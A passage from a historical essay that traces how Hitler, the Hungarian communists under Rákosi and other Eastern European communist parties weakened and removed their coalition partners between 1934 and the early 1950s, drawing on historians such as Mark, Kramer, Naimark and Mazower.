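The SA and the conservatives were each a possible danger to Hitler, but they feared each other more than they feared him. Papen's speech at Marburg and the army's complaints gave Hitler a respectable reason to attack the SA. Once the SS was shooting SA leaders as traitors, it could kill conservatives on the same charge. The officers who might have defended the conservatives had already agreed to help with the purge.

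Historians differ about which group mattered more to Hitler. USHMM concludes that he acted primarily to keep the professional army, which he needed for rearmament and war, and only partly to prevent a conservative opposition from forming. Longerich puts more weight on the variety of the victims, arguing that Hitler was still in control of the killers and that the targets were deliberately arbitrary, to spread fear. The two accounts are compatible, since the army's demands explain why Hitler attacked the SA that summer, and its help made it safe for him to kill so many others too.

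Hitler removed the other parties one after another in 1933. The 1934 purge was closer to Machiavelli's advice to inflict all necessary injuries at once. Hitler could follow that advice because the army, his strongest remaining ally, supported him.

### The oath of August 1934

On 1 August, while President Hindenburg was still alive, the cabinet decreed that his powers would pass to Hitler when he died. In the Virginia Holocaust Museum's text of the decree, the names of Papen, Blomberg and Seldte appear below Hitler's. The Enabling Act had expressly left the president's powers untouched, so the ministers were ignoring one of the few limits they had set in 1933.

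Hindenburg died the next morning, and soldiers across Germany took a new oath the same day. Their earlier oath had been to the nation, but now they swore unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name. Blomberg and Reichenau had written it themselves. They seem to have thought that a personal bond would also tie Hitler to the army, but the oath put no obligation on him. On 19 August a large majority of voters approved his new position.

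Hitler wrote to Blomberg the following day and promised to keep the army as the nation's only armed force. He had already made the SS independent of the SA on 20 July, as a reward for its part in the purge. But in September Blomberg signed an order that let the SS form its own armed regiments. The SS, which was smaller and much better disciplined, soon replaced the large, badly armed SA as the army's rival. By 1937 Himmler also controlled every police force in Germany.

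The SA survived under Lutze, who had reported Röhm's insult. Its membership fell from 2.9 million in August 1934 to 1.2 million in April 1938, and it never regained its political influence.

### Blomberg and Fritsch, 1938

The army benefited from its bargain with Hitler for more than three years. He brought back conscription in March 1935, and the officers got the large modern army they had wanted since 1919. But in November 1937 he told his senior commanders that he meant to take Austria and Czechoslovakia, and Blomberg and Fritsch objected.

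In January 1938 Blomberg married a much younger woman, with Hitler and Göring as witnesses. Within days the police found that she had posed for pornographic photographs and had a record as a prostitute. Göring, who wanted Blomberg's post as war minister, took the file to Hitler, and Blomberg resigned on 27 January. Göring and Heydrich also brought out an old Gestapo file in which a blackmailer accused Fritsch of homosexual acts. Hitler forced Fritsch out on 4 February.

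Hitler does not seem to have planned this. The news about Blomberg's wife shocked him, and at their last meeting Blomberg himself suggested that Hitler take over the ministry. But he made full use of the scandal. On 4 February he abolished the war ministry, took direct command of the armed forces and retired or transferred dozens of other senior officers. He dismissed Papen from Vienna at the same time.

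Göring and Heydrich had worked with the army against Röhm in 1934, and the purge had strengthened the police who now supplied the evidence against Fritsch. The generals no longer had a president to appeal to, and their soldiers had sworn to obey Hitler. None of them used force to defend Fritsch. A military court cleared Fritsch in March, after the blackmailer admitted confusing him with a retired cavalry captain named Frisch, but Hitler did not give him back his command.

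## How did Hungary's communists take their coalition partners apart?

The Independent Smallholders' Party won 57 per cent of the vote in Hungary's election of 4 November 1945, and the communists won 17 per cent. By the end of 1948 the Smallholders were a satellite party, their best-known leaders were in exile or in custody, and the communists had absorbed the Social Democrats. Unlike Lenin, Mussolini and Hitler, the communist leader Mátyás Rákosi had the backing of a foreign army, the Soviet troops who had occupied Hungary at the end of the war.

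Rákosi's *Népi demokráciánk útja* ("The Path of Our People's Democracy", 1952), a lecture at his party's college, is a rare account of such a campaign by the man who ran it. But he was speaking as the victor, and he left out a lot.

### A majority that had to share power

Hungary had fought on Germany's side, so until a peace treaty took effect its government answered to an Allied Control Commission, which Soviet officers dominated. Four parties had governed together since December 1944. Most peasants supported the Smallholders, as did most middle-class townspeople by 1945. The communists and the Social Democrats competed for industrial workers. The small National Peasant Party appealed to poor villagers, and Rákosi said the communists had supported it from the start so that the Smallholders could not pose as the only peasant party.

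Before the election, Soviet officials suggested that the parties run on an agreed list that divided the seats in advance, according to The Spectator's *The Struggle in Hungary* (1947). The Smallholders refused and won about 245 of the 409 elected seats. In an independent country they could have governed alone, but the Soviet authorities insisted on a coalition.

The Smallholders' leaders planned to keep making concessions until Hungary regained its sovereignty. *Strike a Blow!*, an article in the Hungarian history magazine Rubicon, calls this plan misguided. It made some sense in 1945, because a peace treaty would end the Control Commission and might send the Soviet army home. But the treaty took effect only on 15 September 1947, and it let the Soviet Union keep troops in Hungary to guard its supply lines to Austria. The Smallholders had to hold out for nearly two years, and the communists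 also knew when the treaty would take effect.

After the election the communists demanded the interior ministry, which commanded the police, and the post of deputy prime minister for Rákosi. They got both after some haggling. In February 1946 the Smallholder Zoltán Tildy became president of the new republic and his colleague Ferenc Nagy became prime minister. According to The Orange Files' online history *The Second Hungarian Republic (1946–1949)*, the Smallholders held only seven of the sixteen cabinet posts, while the communists and Social Democrats had four each and the National Peasants one. The Smallholders had three-fifths of the deputies but a minority of the cabinet, and they had given up the police, as the German conservatives did in Prussia.

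### The first expulsions, March 1946

The communists began by defending the land reform, which many people supported. In 1945 the government had divided the great estates among more than half a million peasants. After the Smallholders' victory, former owners went to court to get their land back. Rákosi mentioned one district where they had recovered 18 per cent of the land by January 1946. Frightened peasants asked the communists for help, and the party organised crowds that drove unpopular officials out of hundreds of villages and towns.

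On 5 March 1946 the communists, the Social Democrats, the National Peasants and the trade union council formed the Left Bloc, whose parties held just under 40 per cent of the seats in parliament. Two days later the bloc held a rally in Budapest, which Rákosi said more than 400,000 people attended. The bloc wanted the Smallholders to expel their "reactionary" deputies, guarantee the land reform, bring more industry under state control and let the unions help to purge the civil service.

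The Smallholders agreed to all of it. On 12 March they expelled Dezső Sulyok, who wanted a firmer line against the communists, and a group of other deputies. The Orange Files counts 20 in all, while Rákosi and Rubicon give 21. The party's leaders hoped this would satisfy the Left Bloc. Abroad, The Spectator thought the demand "no doubt justified". The party kept about 55 per cent of the elected seats, but it had lost the members most willing to resist and had accepted that its rivals could decide who belonged to it.

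The same day, parliament passed Law VII, which made it a crime to try to overthrow the democratic order. Margit Slachta, an independent deputy, wanted the law to say that it covered only unlawful actions, but she had almost no support. Sulyok's group called it the "executioner's law". Most Smallholders voted for it, and within a year the police were using it against them.

That spring the government also began dismissing some 60,000 state employees, using information from the communist-controlled trade union council. In the summer, after somebody shot two Soviet officers in Budapest, the Soviet deputy head of the Control Commission demanded a ban on several Christian and nationalist youth groups. Nagy responded by giving the interior minister, the communist László Rajk, sole authority over such organisations. Rajk dissolved about 1,450 of them by the end of the year. The Smallholders depended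 heavily on Catholic and village voters, so they lost many of their allies outside parliament.

### The Smallholders against the Freedom Party

Seventeen of the expelled deputies founded the Hungarian Freedom Party under Sulyok. It called for neutrality, openly opposed the communists, and eventually rivaled the Smallholders. Rubicon describes the Smallholders attacking the Freedom Party, even though the two had obvious reasons to cooperate. The parties were competing for the same voters. The Smallholders had also expelled these men to prove that they were reliable partners, and defending them would have undermined that effort.

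The communists kept pressuring the deputies who remained. In July 1946 a communist crowd stopped Zoltán Pfeiffer, the Smallholder state secretary at the justice ministry, from speaking in the town of Makó. In *A makói Pfeiffer-affér* (2004), a study of the incident, Medgyesi notes that the communists and the Left Bloc regularly broke up their rivals' meetings from 1946 on.

### The "conspiracy"

Pfeiffer had exposed illegal acts by the communist police, and there were few show trials while he was at the justice ministry. On 18 December 1946 communist pressure forced him to resign, and his party's leaders let him go. A few days later the political police announced that they had discovered a conspiracy against the republic. The communist Gábor Péter led this force, which had been known since October as the ÁVO (State Protection Department).

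The accused belonged to the Hungarian Fraternal Community, a secretive nationalist society from before the war. Most of its members now supported the Smallholders, and some met to talk about a Hungary without the communists once the country was independent. *The Hungarian National Museum History Exhibition Guide 4* (Baják and Ihász, 2008) says that the investigators presented such criticism as an attempt to restore the pre-war regime. The ÁVO tortured its prisoners until they confessed. Outsiders found the case hard to judge, and in June 1947 a writer in The Spectator (1947) still reported that the police had discovered a plot, but mentioned doubts about it.

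The police eventually arrested about 260 people, including a minister and seven Smallholder deputies. Sources differ on whether the police waited for parliament to lift the deputies' immunity. The communists wanted the Smallholders to disown the prisoners, and organised crowds to march through Budapest with mass-produced placards about fascist plotters. The Smallholders expelled their arrested deputies. Courts later sentenced twelve of the accused to between three and fifteen years in prison, and György Donáth, a leader of the society, to death.

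According to Rákosi, most of the Social Democrats' leaders sided with the Smallholders that winter and offered to mediate. They also demanded new elections to the factory committees, which he took as an attempt to distract the workers. He rejected the mediation and, by his own account, made sure that the first few dozen factories voted heavily against the Social Democrats, who then dropped the demand.

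Rákosi said that the conspiracy affair let his party, which had until then advanced slowly and carefully, pursue its goal more boldly. The Smallholders could no longer delay the communists by giving up a few deputies, because anyone who confessed could name someone more senior.

### The arrest of Béla Kovács

Béla Kovács, the Smallholders' general secretary, had said repeatedly that the party would make no more concessions, and he opposed an early election. The confessions named him as the head of an armed spy ring. This time parliament refused to lift his immunity.

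Nagy was still looking for a compromise. He agreed with Rákosi and the Social Democrat leader, Árpád Szakasits, that Kovács would go to ÁVO headquarters for questioning but would not be arrested. When Sulyok warned parliament that a state that ignored its own laws would not last, Nagy was as indignant as Rákosi. Kovács wanted to put his case to the deputies, but his party's leaders, including Nagy, President Tildy and the speaker, Béla Varga, persuaded him to report to the police instead.

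Soviet soldiers took Kovács from his flat at about eight in the evening on 25 February 1947. Rubicon relates that earlier that day Pfeiffer had gone to the headquarters as Kovács's lawyer, threatened to open every door until he found him, and got him out. Varga told parliament about the arrest the next day, and the deputies heard the news in silence. Kovács spent eight years in Soviet prisons and camps.

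Parliamentary immunity had protected Béla Kovács from the Hungarian police, but it did not stop the Soviet army, and a firmer stand by his party would probably not have saved him. If the party had held firm, though, the Soviets would have had to arrest him while parliament was openly defending him. Instead, they took him just after his own colleagues had sent him to the police.

### Ferenc Nagy resigns by telephone

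In mid-May Nagy went on holiday to Switzerland, partly to get away from the pressure. While he was away, the ÁVO arrested his secretary, and Rákosi telephoned to say that the Control Commission had evidence of Nagy's part in the conspiracy. The cabinet then called on him to come home and clear himself. Rákosi said the decision was unanimous, which would mean the Smallholder ministers voted for it too.

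If Nagy went back, he could expect to share Kovács's fate, but his small son was still in Hungary. On 30 May the state news agency announced that he had resigned, though he had not yet done so. He resigned on 1 June, after the government let his family join him. Lajos Dinnyés, the Smallholder who replaced him, told reporters "we are not kidnappers" and said that the boy had travelled in a car that Stalin had given to Nagy. Rákosi boasted that his party had "seized the reins of government before the United States could rub its eyes". Both men are quoted in a press report held in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

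Varga fled the country on 3 June, and the Smallholders expelled both men that day. The party still held the premiership through Dinnyés, but he was on good terms with the communists. Over the summer the party broke up, and former members formed several new opposition parties.

### The election of August 1947

Rákosi wanted a new election while the opposition was in confusion. In July parliament passed an electoral law that barred anybody who had sat for the governing parties of 1935 to 1944 from running. People called this clause the "Lex Sulyok" because it was aimed mainly at Sulyok, the leader of the Freedom Party. His party dissolved itself in protest, so the Smallholders lost a rival shortly before their own vote collapsed.

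The law also let people vote away from home with a certificate printed on blue paper. On 31 August communist activists travelled between polling stations with stacks of these certificates. Péter, the police chief, put the number of false votes at about 62,000. The Orange Files gives historians' estimates of between 120,000 and 200,000. Rubicon gives a figure of 208,000 and adds that some 600,000 people, most of them likely opponents of the communists, had been left off the electoral roll.

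The communists came first with 1.1 million votes, or 22 per cent. They finished nearly 287,000 votes ahead of the next party, the Catholic Democratic People's Party, a lead larger than even the highest estimate of the false votes. The blue slips may have mattered more by lifting the coalition over a threshold in the new law, which gave its four parties 80 per cent of the seats on the national list if together they won at least 60 per cent of the vote. They won 60.7 per cent, and would have fallen short without about 90,000 of the communist votes. The historians' estimates of the false votes are all higher than that.

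The Smallholders lost 71 per cent of their 1945 vote. But the parties outside the Left Bloc still held a narrow majority, 208 of the 411 seats, and could in theory have formed a government together. The Social Democrats demanded the interior ministry, but the communists refused. The Smallholders, now under leaders who favoured working with the communists, chose to renew the old coalition. Dinnyés remained prime minister, with five communists in a cabinet of fifteen.

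### The end of Pfeiffer's party

Pfeiffer's Hungarian Independence Party won about 670,000 votes and 49 seats only five weeks after he founded it. In October the four coalition parties and the small Radical Party asked the electoral committee to cancel this result. They alleged that Pfeiffer's supporters had forged about a quarter of the signatures the party needed to stand.

By Rákosi's account, the Social Democrat leaders said openly that they were defending Pfeiffer because his removal would strengthen the communists. They gave way at the last moment, after a debate until dawn, under pressure from the communists and from their own members. The Smallholders had themselves been calling for Pfeiffer's party to be dissolved.

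The ÁVO was investigating Pfeiffer for conspiracy, and on 4 November a parliamentary committee lifted his immunity. He escaped to Austria. On 20 November the electoral committee cancelled his party's 49 seats and Rajk dissolved the party. The seats were left empty, so parliament shrank from 411 members to 362, and the share held by the Left Bloc's 203 deputies rose from just under half to 56 per cent. The Smallholders had helped to destroy the only majority that could have governed without the communists, and the Social Democrats had voted for this even though they foresaw the result.

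### The Social Democrats

The Social Democrats were next. Their right wing had already lost its leader, Károly Peyer, who opposed closer ties with the communists. His own party had removed him from his posts early in 1947. In November parliament lifted his immunity too, and he fled abroad.

The communists now demanded that the Social Democrats merge with them. They set up a special committee to discredit Social Democrat leaders and encouraged the party's members to change sides. Rákosi said that 40,000 people, most of them Social Democrat workers from Budapest, applied to join the communists in the week before 15 February 1948. It is hard to know how many did so willingly, because the communists controlled the police and much of the economy.

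On 18 February the Social Democrats who favoured the merger expelled 40 colleagues, including the industry minister, Antal Bán, and the deputy speaker of parliament, Anna Kéthly. They promised a congress to approve the merger, and asked the communists to stop recruiting Social Democrats until then. In March a court sentenced two former Social Democrat state secretaries to life in prison in a case against the managers of an explosives company. The two parties merged on 12 June as the Hungarian Workers' Party. Szakasits became its president, but Rákosi, the general secretary, held the real power.

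Time's 1948 report *Arpad Up* says that President Tildy had stayed in office for nearly three years while the communists gradually weakened his party. In July the ÁVO arrested his son-in-law, a diplomat, for treason. Tildy resigned within days and was put under house arrest, and Szakasits succeeded him as president. The government executed the son-in-law in December.

### Rákosi's explanation

Many Hungarian communists had expected a dictatorship as soon as the Soviet army arrived, and complained when their leaders formed a coalition with peasant and middle-class parties. The leaders already meant to end the coalition while they were bargaining with the Smallholders and Social Democrats over ministries and land. Rákosi told his students that in 1945 the leaders discussed the dictatorship of the proletariat only in small party circles, because even a theoretical discussion would have alarmed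 their coalition partners and put off the voters they hoped to win.

Rákosi also explained that the party estimated how its opponents would react and, wherever it could, asked for little at first so that they would find it hard to unite. It first asked for state supervision of the banks, and later for the nationalisation of the three largest. It took over industry in four or five stages spread over years, starting with the mines and then the big engineering works. The land reform spared farms of less than 200 *hold*, about 115 hectares, so most of the richer peasants had no reason to fight it.

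The political police (ÁVO) were the exception. Rákosi said his party claimed this force from the first minute and refused to share its posts according to the parties' strength. This was the demand the partners most needed to refuse, because the ÁVO later produced the evidence against Kovács, Nagy, Pfeiffer and Tildy's son-in-law.

The communists kept the army small rather than share control of a large one, because the other parties wanted command posts in proportion to their seats in parliament. Until 1948 it had about 12,000 men, mostly in small posts along the border, although the peace treaty allowed 65,000 to 70,000. Budapest had no garrison, and the government sometimes had trouble finding a guard of honour for foreign envoys. The Smallholders held the defence ministry for a time, but it gave them hardly any soldiers. The communists took the ministry in the autumn of 1948, after they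 had beaten the other parties, and only then built up the army.

Rákosi was less frank about how much he owed to force. He wanted to show that Hungary had followed Lenin's theory, in which communists first win over most of the workers, so he presented each step as the result of growing popular support. He insisted that the Soviet Union had never intervened by force, and he called Kovács a conspirator without mentioning who had arrested him. But in his memoirs, which Rubicon quotes, he wrote that "the Soviet comrades were right when they took matters into their own hands". He also didn't mention the blue slips, and he blamed the election-day disorder on the Social Democrats and Rajk, whom his regime had since hanged as a traitor.

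His account of the hidden aim and the tiny army is easier to believe because neither fits well with his story of a party carried to power by the workers. But he was looking back on a success, which makes events look more deliberate than they may have been. In *Dark Continent*, a history of twentieth-century Europe, Mazower (1998) argues that commentators later imposed the idea of salami tactics on a much more improvised process.

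### Who coined "salami tactics"?

In the Hungarian text of the lecture, Rákosi says that people at the time called the daily work of carving away the Smallholders' "reactionaries" *szalámi taktika*, and he does not claim the phrase as his own. An English abridgement, Rakosi's *How we took over Hungary* (1952), makes this look like a boast by translating it as "This work we called 'Salami Tactics'", whereas the version in *Salami and Reparations* keeps the impersonal wording. Time's *Salami Tactics*, an April 1952 article that helped make the phrase famous in English, has him compare his method to cutting a salami "thin slice after thin slice", words that do not appear in the Hungarian.

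The image was in use years earlier. *Salami Tactics*, Popik's collection of early uses, reproduces an Oxford English Dictionary entry that cites Time's Latin American edition of 9 June 1947. The magazine reported that, a week after Nagy's resignation, people in Budapest were saying that "Rakosi has eaten the last of the salami". The historian Norman Stone has suggested that Pfeiffer invented the phrase, which is possible but unproven. The 1947 joke sounds more like one that Rákosi's opponents made about him than one he made himself.

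## Was the pattern in Eastern Europe planned from the start?

Stalin wanted communists to dominate the governments of Eastern Europe before his army reached most of the region, but he does not seem to have decided in advance when or how they would remove their partners. By the end of 1948 communists ruled Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, but their partners had lost their independence at very different speeds.

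### Seton-Watson's three stages

The British historian Hugh Seton-Watson described a common pattern in *The East European Revolution* (1950). It began with a genuine coalition, in which several parties kept their own leaders, organisations and aims. In the bogus coalition that followed, other parties still had ministers, but the communists chose these ministers, and the real opposition worked outside the government under growing harassment. It ended in a "monolithic" regime, in which one communist-run organisation held control and any surviving parties were its satellites.

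| Country | Genuine coalition | Fate of leading partners | Socialists merged with communists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Hardly at all | Mikołajczyk fled, October 1947 | December 1948 |
| Bulgaria | A few months from September 1944 | Petkov hanged, September 1947 | August 1948 |
| Romania | August 1944 to March 1945 | Tătărescu forced out, November 1947 | February 1948 |
| Czechoslovakia | April 1945 to February 1948 | Twelve ministers resigned, February 1948 | June 1948 |

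The stages fit Bulgaria and Romania best, though historians disagree about how genuine even their first coalitions were. Kramer, in *Stalin, Soviet Policy, and the Consolidation of a Communist Bloc*, calls them "mostly cosmetic" and thinks the communists wanted them mainly to avoid early friction with the United States and Britain. Poland practically began with a bogus coalition, while Czechoslovakia went from a genuine one to communist rule in a few days. Mazower points out that Soviet theorists also saw the region moving towards communism in stages. He suspects that they and Seton-Watson both wanted the events to be more orderly than they were.

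### Poland and Bulgaria

In Poland, the Soviet Union had installed a communist-led government before the communists' best-known partner, Stanisław Mikołajczyk, joined it. At Yalta in February 1945, the United States and Britain agreed to recognise this government if it took in other democratic leaders. Mikołajczyk, a peasant politician who had headed the Polish government in exile in London, returned that summer as deputy prime minister and minister of agriculture. The communists kept the ministry that ran the secret police. Soviet troops had also been hunting down the Home Army, the main non-communist resistance force, since 1944, so Mikołajczyk had no armed force to back up his support among voters.

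Mikołajczyk's Polish People's Party soon had more members than the communist party, and he refused to run on a joint list with the communists. Before the election of January 1947, police arrested many of his candidates, and officials struck his party off the ballot in 10 of the 52 districts. The official count gave the communist-led bloc 394 of the 444 seats. In October, Mikołajczyk heard that he was about to lose his parliamentary immunity and escaped abroad with the help of American and British diplomats. Their governments had helped get him into the cabinet but would not use force to protect him.

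The Bulgarian communists helped choose Nikola Petkov, the ally they later killed. They took power with the Agrarian Union and two smaller groups in September 1944, as the Soviet army arrived. Georgi Dimitrov, a Bulgarian who directed foreign communist parties from Moscow, soon advised his comrades to replace the Agrarians' leader with Petkov, whom he expected to be easier to manage. British codebreakers intercepted the message. *Revolution by Degrees* (Mark, 2001), a study of Moscow's orders to these parties, cites it among many others.

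Dimitrov had misjudged Petkov. By August 1945 Petkov had left the government, and with Western support he got that month's election postponed. In October 1946 his opposition bloc won about 100 of the 465 seats in a new assembly. The communists had a reason to tolerate him while Bulgaria waited for its peace treaty. Police arrested him in parliament in June 1947, the same week the American Senate approved the treaty. The treaty took effect on 15 September, and the government hanged him on 23 September. The United States recognised the government eight days later.

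### Tătărescu, who cooperated

Gheorghe Tătărescu had twice been prime minister of Romania and led a breakaway group of its National Liberal Party. According to Dimitrov's diary, Stalin told the Romanian communists Ana Pauker and Gheorghe Gheorghiu-Dej in January 1945 not to scare off anti-German "bourgeois" politicians, and named Tătărescu's group in particular. Two months later a Soviet envoy forced the king to appoint a left-wing government with Tătărescu as foreign minister. The communists openly held only the interior, justice and transport ministries, but Mark found that six other ministers were secretly members of the Communist Party.

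Tătărescu made the government look respectable, kept the Liberals divided and ran with the communists in the rigged election of November 1946. In 1947 he began to criticise the government's economic policy and its arrests. That autumn the regime put Iuliu Maniu, the leader of the National Peasant Party, on trial for treason, and prosecutors implicated officials of Tătărescu's ministry. The communists forced Tătărescu out in November, and Pauker took his post. Police arrested him in 1950 and held him until 1955.

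Maniu, who had refused to cooperate, got a life sentence and died in prison in 1953. Tătărescu's cooperation gained him more than two and a half years in office and a shorter time in prison. But he was useful to the communists only while they needed to divide the Liberals and reassure Western governments, and by late 1947 they cared much less about either.

### Prague, February 1948

Soviet troops left Czechoslovakia at the end of 1945, and the communists won 38 per cent of the vote in a free election the following May. Kramer attributes much of this support to Czech gratitude for the Soviet defeat of Germany and anger at the Western powers, which had let Hitler take part of the country in 1938. The communist leader Klement Gottwald became prime minister in a coalition of all the legal parties, and his party also held the interior ministry.

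In February 1948 the interior minister replaced eight police commanders in Prague with communists and ignored a cabinet vote to reverse the decision. On 20 February twelve ministers from three parties resigned in protest. They expected President Edvard Beneš to refuse their resignations or call an early election, in which they thought the communists would lose ground. But they had not persuaded the Social Democrats to join them, and 14 of the 26 ministers stayed, so the government did not fall.

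The communists armed a workers' militia, filled the streets with supporters and sent "action committees" to take over ministries and newspapers. On 25 February Beneš accepted the resignations, and Gottwald replaced the ministers with members of their own parties who were willing to work with him. Russia's Left SRs had also resigned from their ministries in 1918, but they kept posts in the political police for several months. The Czechoslovak ministers had resigned because they had lost all influence in the police.

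### The merger in the Soviet zone of Germany

In the Soviet zone of Germany, the Social Democrats were the first major partner to lose their independence. Their leaders in Berlin proposed a merger in the summer of 1945, but the communists turned them down. The communists changed their minds after the communist parties in Hungary and Austria did badly in elections that November. Soviet officers then pressed the Social Democrats to agree and arrested some of those who resisted. In the western sectors of Berlin, where the Soviet authorities could not prevent a vote, more than four-fifths of the party members who took part rejected an immediate merger.

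The Communists and Social Democrats in the Soviet zone of Germany merged in April 1946 as the Socialist Unity Party. A rule initially gave each side an equal number of leading posts, but it lapsed in 1949. The Christian Democrats, a middle-class party, became a satellite only in 1949, according to Mark. In Hungary the communists had broken the largest non-socialist party before they absorbed the Social Democrats. The German communists absorbed the Social Democrats first, and only after rejecting the merger themselves, so they were probably not following a fixed order of removal.

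### Moscow's instructions to the communist parties

The best evidence for a plan comes from messages the partners never saw. In May 1943 Stalin dissolved the Comintern, the organisation through which Moscow directed foreign communist parties, but Dimitrov and his staff continued its work in secret. Mark shows that by then they had a common policy for Europe. Each communist party was to form a "national front" with peasants, intellectuals and small businessmen, promise elections and land reform, and avoid talk of revolution.

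In April 1943, Moscow complained to the Polish communists that parts of their programme read almost like the Soviet constitution. It told them to promise a democratic order and guarantee peasants their farms. In July 1944, the Polish party's bureau in Moscow recommended "concessions and compromises which will split our opponents without fundamentally altering our aim". Mark argues that Stalin cannot have adopted this policy in response to Western pressure, because the United States and Britain deferred to him in Eastern Europe until the autumn of 1944.

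The leaders of the Romanian party discussed the same policy on 7 March 1945, the day after Tătărescu and the other ministers took office. Pauker wanted the organisations in the front to have their own public image and some initiative, but to follow the party's line. She also proposed sending active opponents to camps. Vasile Luca, her deputy, wanted voters to give the communists more credit for the government's achievements, but warned that this did not mean the party should "begin to talk about our final purpose".

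All this is strong evidence that the communists were deceiving their partners about their aims, but weaker evidence that they already planned to destroy them. On Mark's reading, they expected land reform and competent government to win them a majority, and the other parties to accept a subordinate place. The Hungarian communists were so confident that they were stunned to lose Budapest's municipal election in October 1945. They and the communists in neighbouring countries relied more heavily on force and fraud once it was clear that voters would not give them a majority and their partners would not accept subordination. Stalin had told the Hungarian communists in 1944 that they might have to coexist with other parties for ten or fifteen years, but less than three years later the Smallholders held the premiership only in name.

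### How flexible was Stalin?

Norman Naimark, a historian at Stanford University, writes in *Stalin and the Fate of Europe* that there is "very little evidence" that Stalin had a preconceived plan for a bloc of Soviet-style states. Bischof, in a review of the same title, considers this the book's most surprising conclusion. In a 2019 Stanford News interview, *Stalin did not want an Iron Curtain to descend, Stanford historian says*, Naimark explains that Stalin looked for chances to expand but was wary of a clash with the Americans and British, so he often discouraged the more radical aims of European communists.

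The answer depends largely on whether Stalin meant what he said about gradual change. At a meeting in 1946, he told Polish leaders that there was "no need to rush" and that their country did not need a dictatorship of the proletariat. Pons reports in *A Continent Divided*, another review of Naimark's book, that Naimark thinks historians should take such statements seriously. But Edward Osóbka-Morawski, Poland's socialist prime minister, was at that meeting, and Mark notes that Stalin used the same argument to keep the Polish Socialists in the coalition until the election was over.

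Stalin had less reason to pretend with the Bulgarian communists. For most of 1946 he restrained them when they wanted to crush Petkov's Agrarians, and even advised them to allow parties outside the governing front. That September he told them they could reach socialism without a dictatorship of the proletariat if they built a party with a wider membership and a modest programme. He said such a party would still be communist, but would give them "a broader mask for the present period". He may well have believed in the gradual route and also meant to deceive people along the way.

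### Finland and Austria

Communists also joined coalition governments in Finland and Austria, and in both countries they held the interior ministry at first. In Austria they lost it after winning only about 5 per cent of the vote in November 1945. In Finland the communist Yrjö Leino kept it until parliament voted him out in May 1948. Control of the police seriously endangered the other parties, as it had in Prussia and Hungary, but it did not guarantee a communist takeover.

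Stalin accepted these outcomes. Under President Juho Kusti Paasikivi, Finland paid the reparations Stalin demanded, stayed out of the Marshall Plan (the American programme of aid for Europe) and signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union in April 1948. Pons describes this as a compromise in which Stalin limited Finland's foreign policy but left its domestic politics alone. Bischof recounts that Soviet leaders objected in 1948 when Austrian communists proposed dividing their country.

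Finland's escape was less secure than this may suggest. History Today's *‘How Finland Survived Stalin’ by Kimmo Rentola review* mentions plans in the late 1940s for a coup to install a communist government. Finland also still had its own army and, apart from a Soviet naval base near Helsinki, no occupying troops. In Austria the Soviet army shared the occupation with American, British and French forces. Stalin held back where a takeover would have been risky, and Poland, Romania and Bulgaria had no comparable protection. Finland and Austria are therefore evidence against a single plan for every country within his reach, but not against an early decision to control the other three.

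### Why the policy hardened

By late 1946 and early 1947 Stalin was urging communists in the region to stop cooperating with other parties and act more boldly. The Cold War is the usual explanation. French and Italian communists lost their places in government in May 1947, and the Americans announced the Marshall Plan in June, so Stalin had less to gain from reassuring Western opinion. In September he founded the Cominform, which brought the European communist parties back under open Soviet direction.

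Kramer shows that the timing does not quite fit, because Soviet officials were planning such an organisation by early 1946, more than a year before the Marshall Plan. He puts more weight on Stalin's troubles at home. Soldiers and refugees had seen how people lived in the West, and Stalin wanted to cut his population off from Western ideas, which meant closing the routes through Eastern Europe as well. Stalin was also fighting nationalist guerrillas in western Ukraine and the Baltic republics. Soviet officials complained in early 1946 that Polish forces were not giving enough timely help against them, and Stalin came to believe that only communist governments would cooperate fully.

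The fate of the Socialist and Social Democratic parties roughly indicates when Moscow began to coordinate the eliminations. Before the Cominform was founded, the communists eliminated their partners at widely scattered times. Afterward, they absorbed these parties in Romania, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland, all in 1948. Local rivalries alone could hardly have produced such similar dates.

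The evidence therefore supports the view that communist control was planned during the war, but that decisions about how quickly to impose it and whom to remove were improvised. For a partner, this was in some ways worse than a detailed plan. Petkov could not have discovered in 1944 that the communists meant to hang him, because they thought he would be useful and had probably not decided to do it. Some of the pressures that later turned Stalin against coalitions, such as the guerrilla war in Ukraine, had nothing to do with how the partners behaved, so good behaviour could not remove those pressures. A partner could see, however, that the communists controlled the police and that he could not stop them if they changed their minds.

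### The trials of leading communists

In June 1948 the Cominform expelled Yugoslavia, whose leader, Josip Broz Tito, had been one of Stalin's most loyal allies. The two men had quarrelled mainly because Tito acted in the Balkans without asking Stalin first. Tito had won power with his own partisan army, and he removed Stalin's supporters from the army and the party before they could overthrow him. Stalin tried sanctions, propaganda and assassination plots, but failed to bring Tito down. He then had the other communist parties search their ranks for people who might imitate Tito.

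László Rajk, Hungary's former interior minister, confessed in September 1949 to spying for Yugoslavia and the United States. His government hanged him in October. In Bulgaria, Traicho Kostov, a deputy prime minister, had angered Stalin by withholding economic information from Soviet officials. Kostov withdrew his confession in court that December, but the government hanged him anyway. In November 1952 a Czechoslovak court tried Rudolf Slánský, the party's former general secretary, with 13 others. Eleven of the 14 were Jews, and the prosecution accused the defendants of a Zionist as well as a Titoist conspiracy. The court sentenced Slánský and ten others to death.

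According to Kramer, Stalin and his aides directly supervised the most important trials. He argues that they wanted to destroy anyone who might seek some independence from Moscow and to frighten everyone else. By early 1951 Stalin also believed that war was coming, and he prepared for it as he had in the late 1930s, by hunting for traitors at home. The hostility to Jews followed his own campaign in the Soviet Union.

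The police built these cases much as Hungary's police had built the conspiracy case against the Smallholders. Rajk had helped to remove the opposition deputies and parties that might have objected to his own arrest. But his power, like Slánský's, came mostly from his posts in the ruling party, so these were purges rather than eliminations of allies. Rajk and Kostov had some standing of their own from working underground at home while rivals such as Rákosi were in Moscow. This may have made them look more dangerous, but it cannot explain the choice of Slánský, who had spent most of the war in the Soviet Union.

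The main pressure also came from outside, from Stalin, who feared losing control of these countries, though local leaders could use the trials to get rid of rivals. The results were uneven. In Poland, Władysław Gomułka had criticised Soviet conduct and refused a place in the new party leadership that Stalin offered him in 1948. The police arrested him in 1951, but he never stood trial, and he returned to power in 1956. Slánský had been far more obedient. In July 1951 his colleagues celebrated his fiftieth birthday and gave him one of the state's highest honours, and in November the police arrested him.

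## Why can a new ruler not guarantee his allies' safety?

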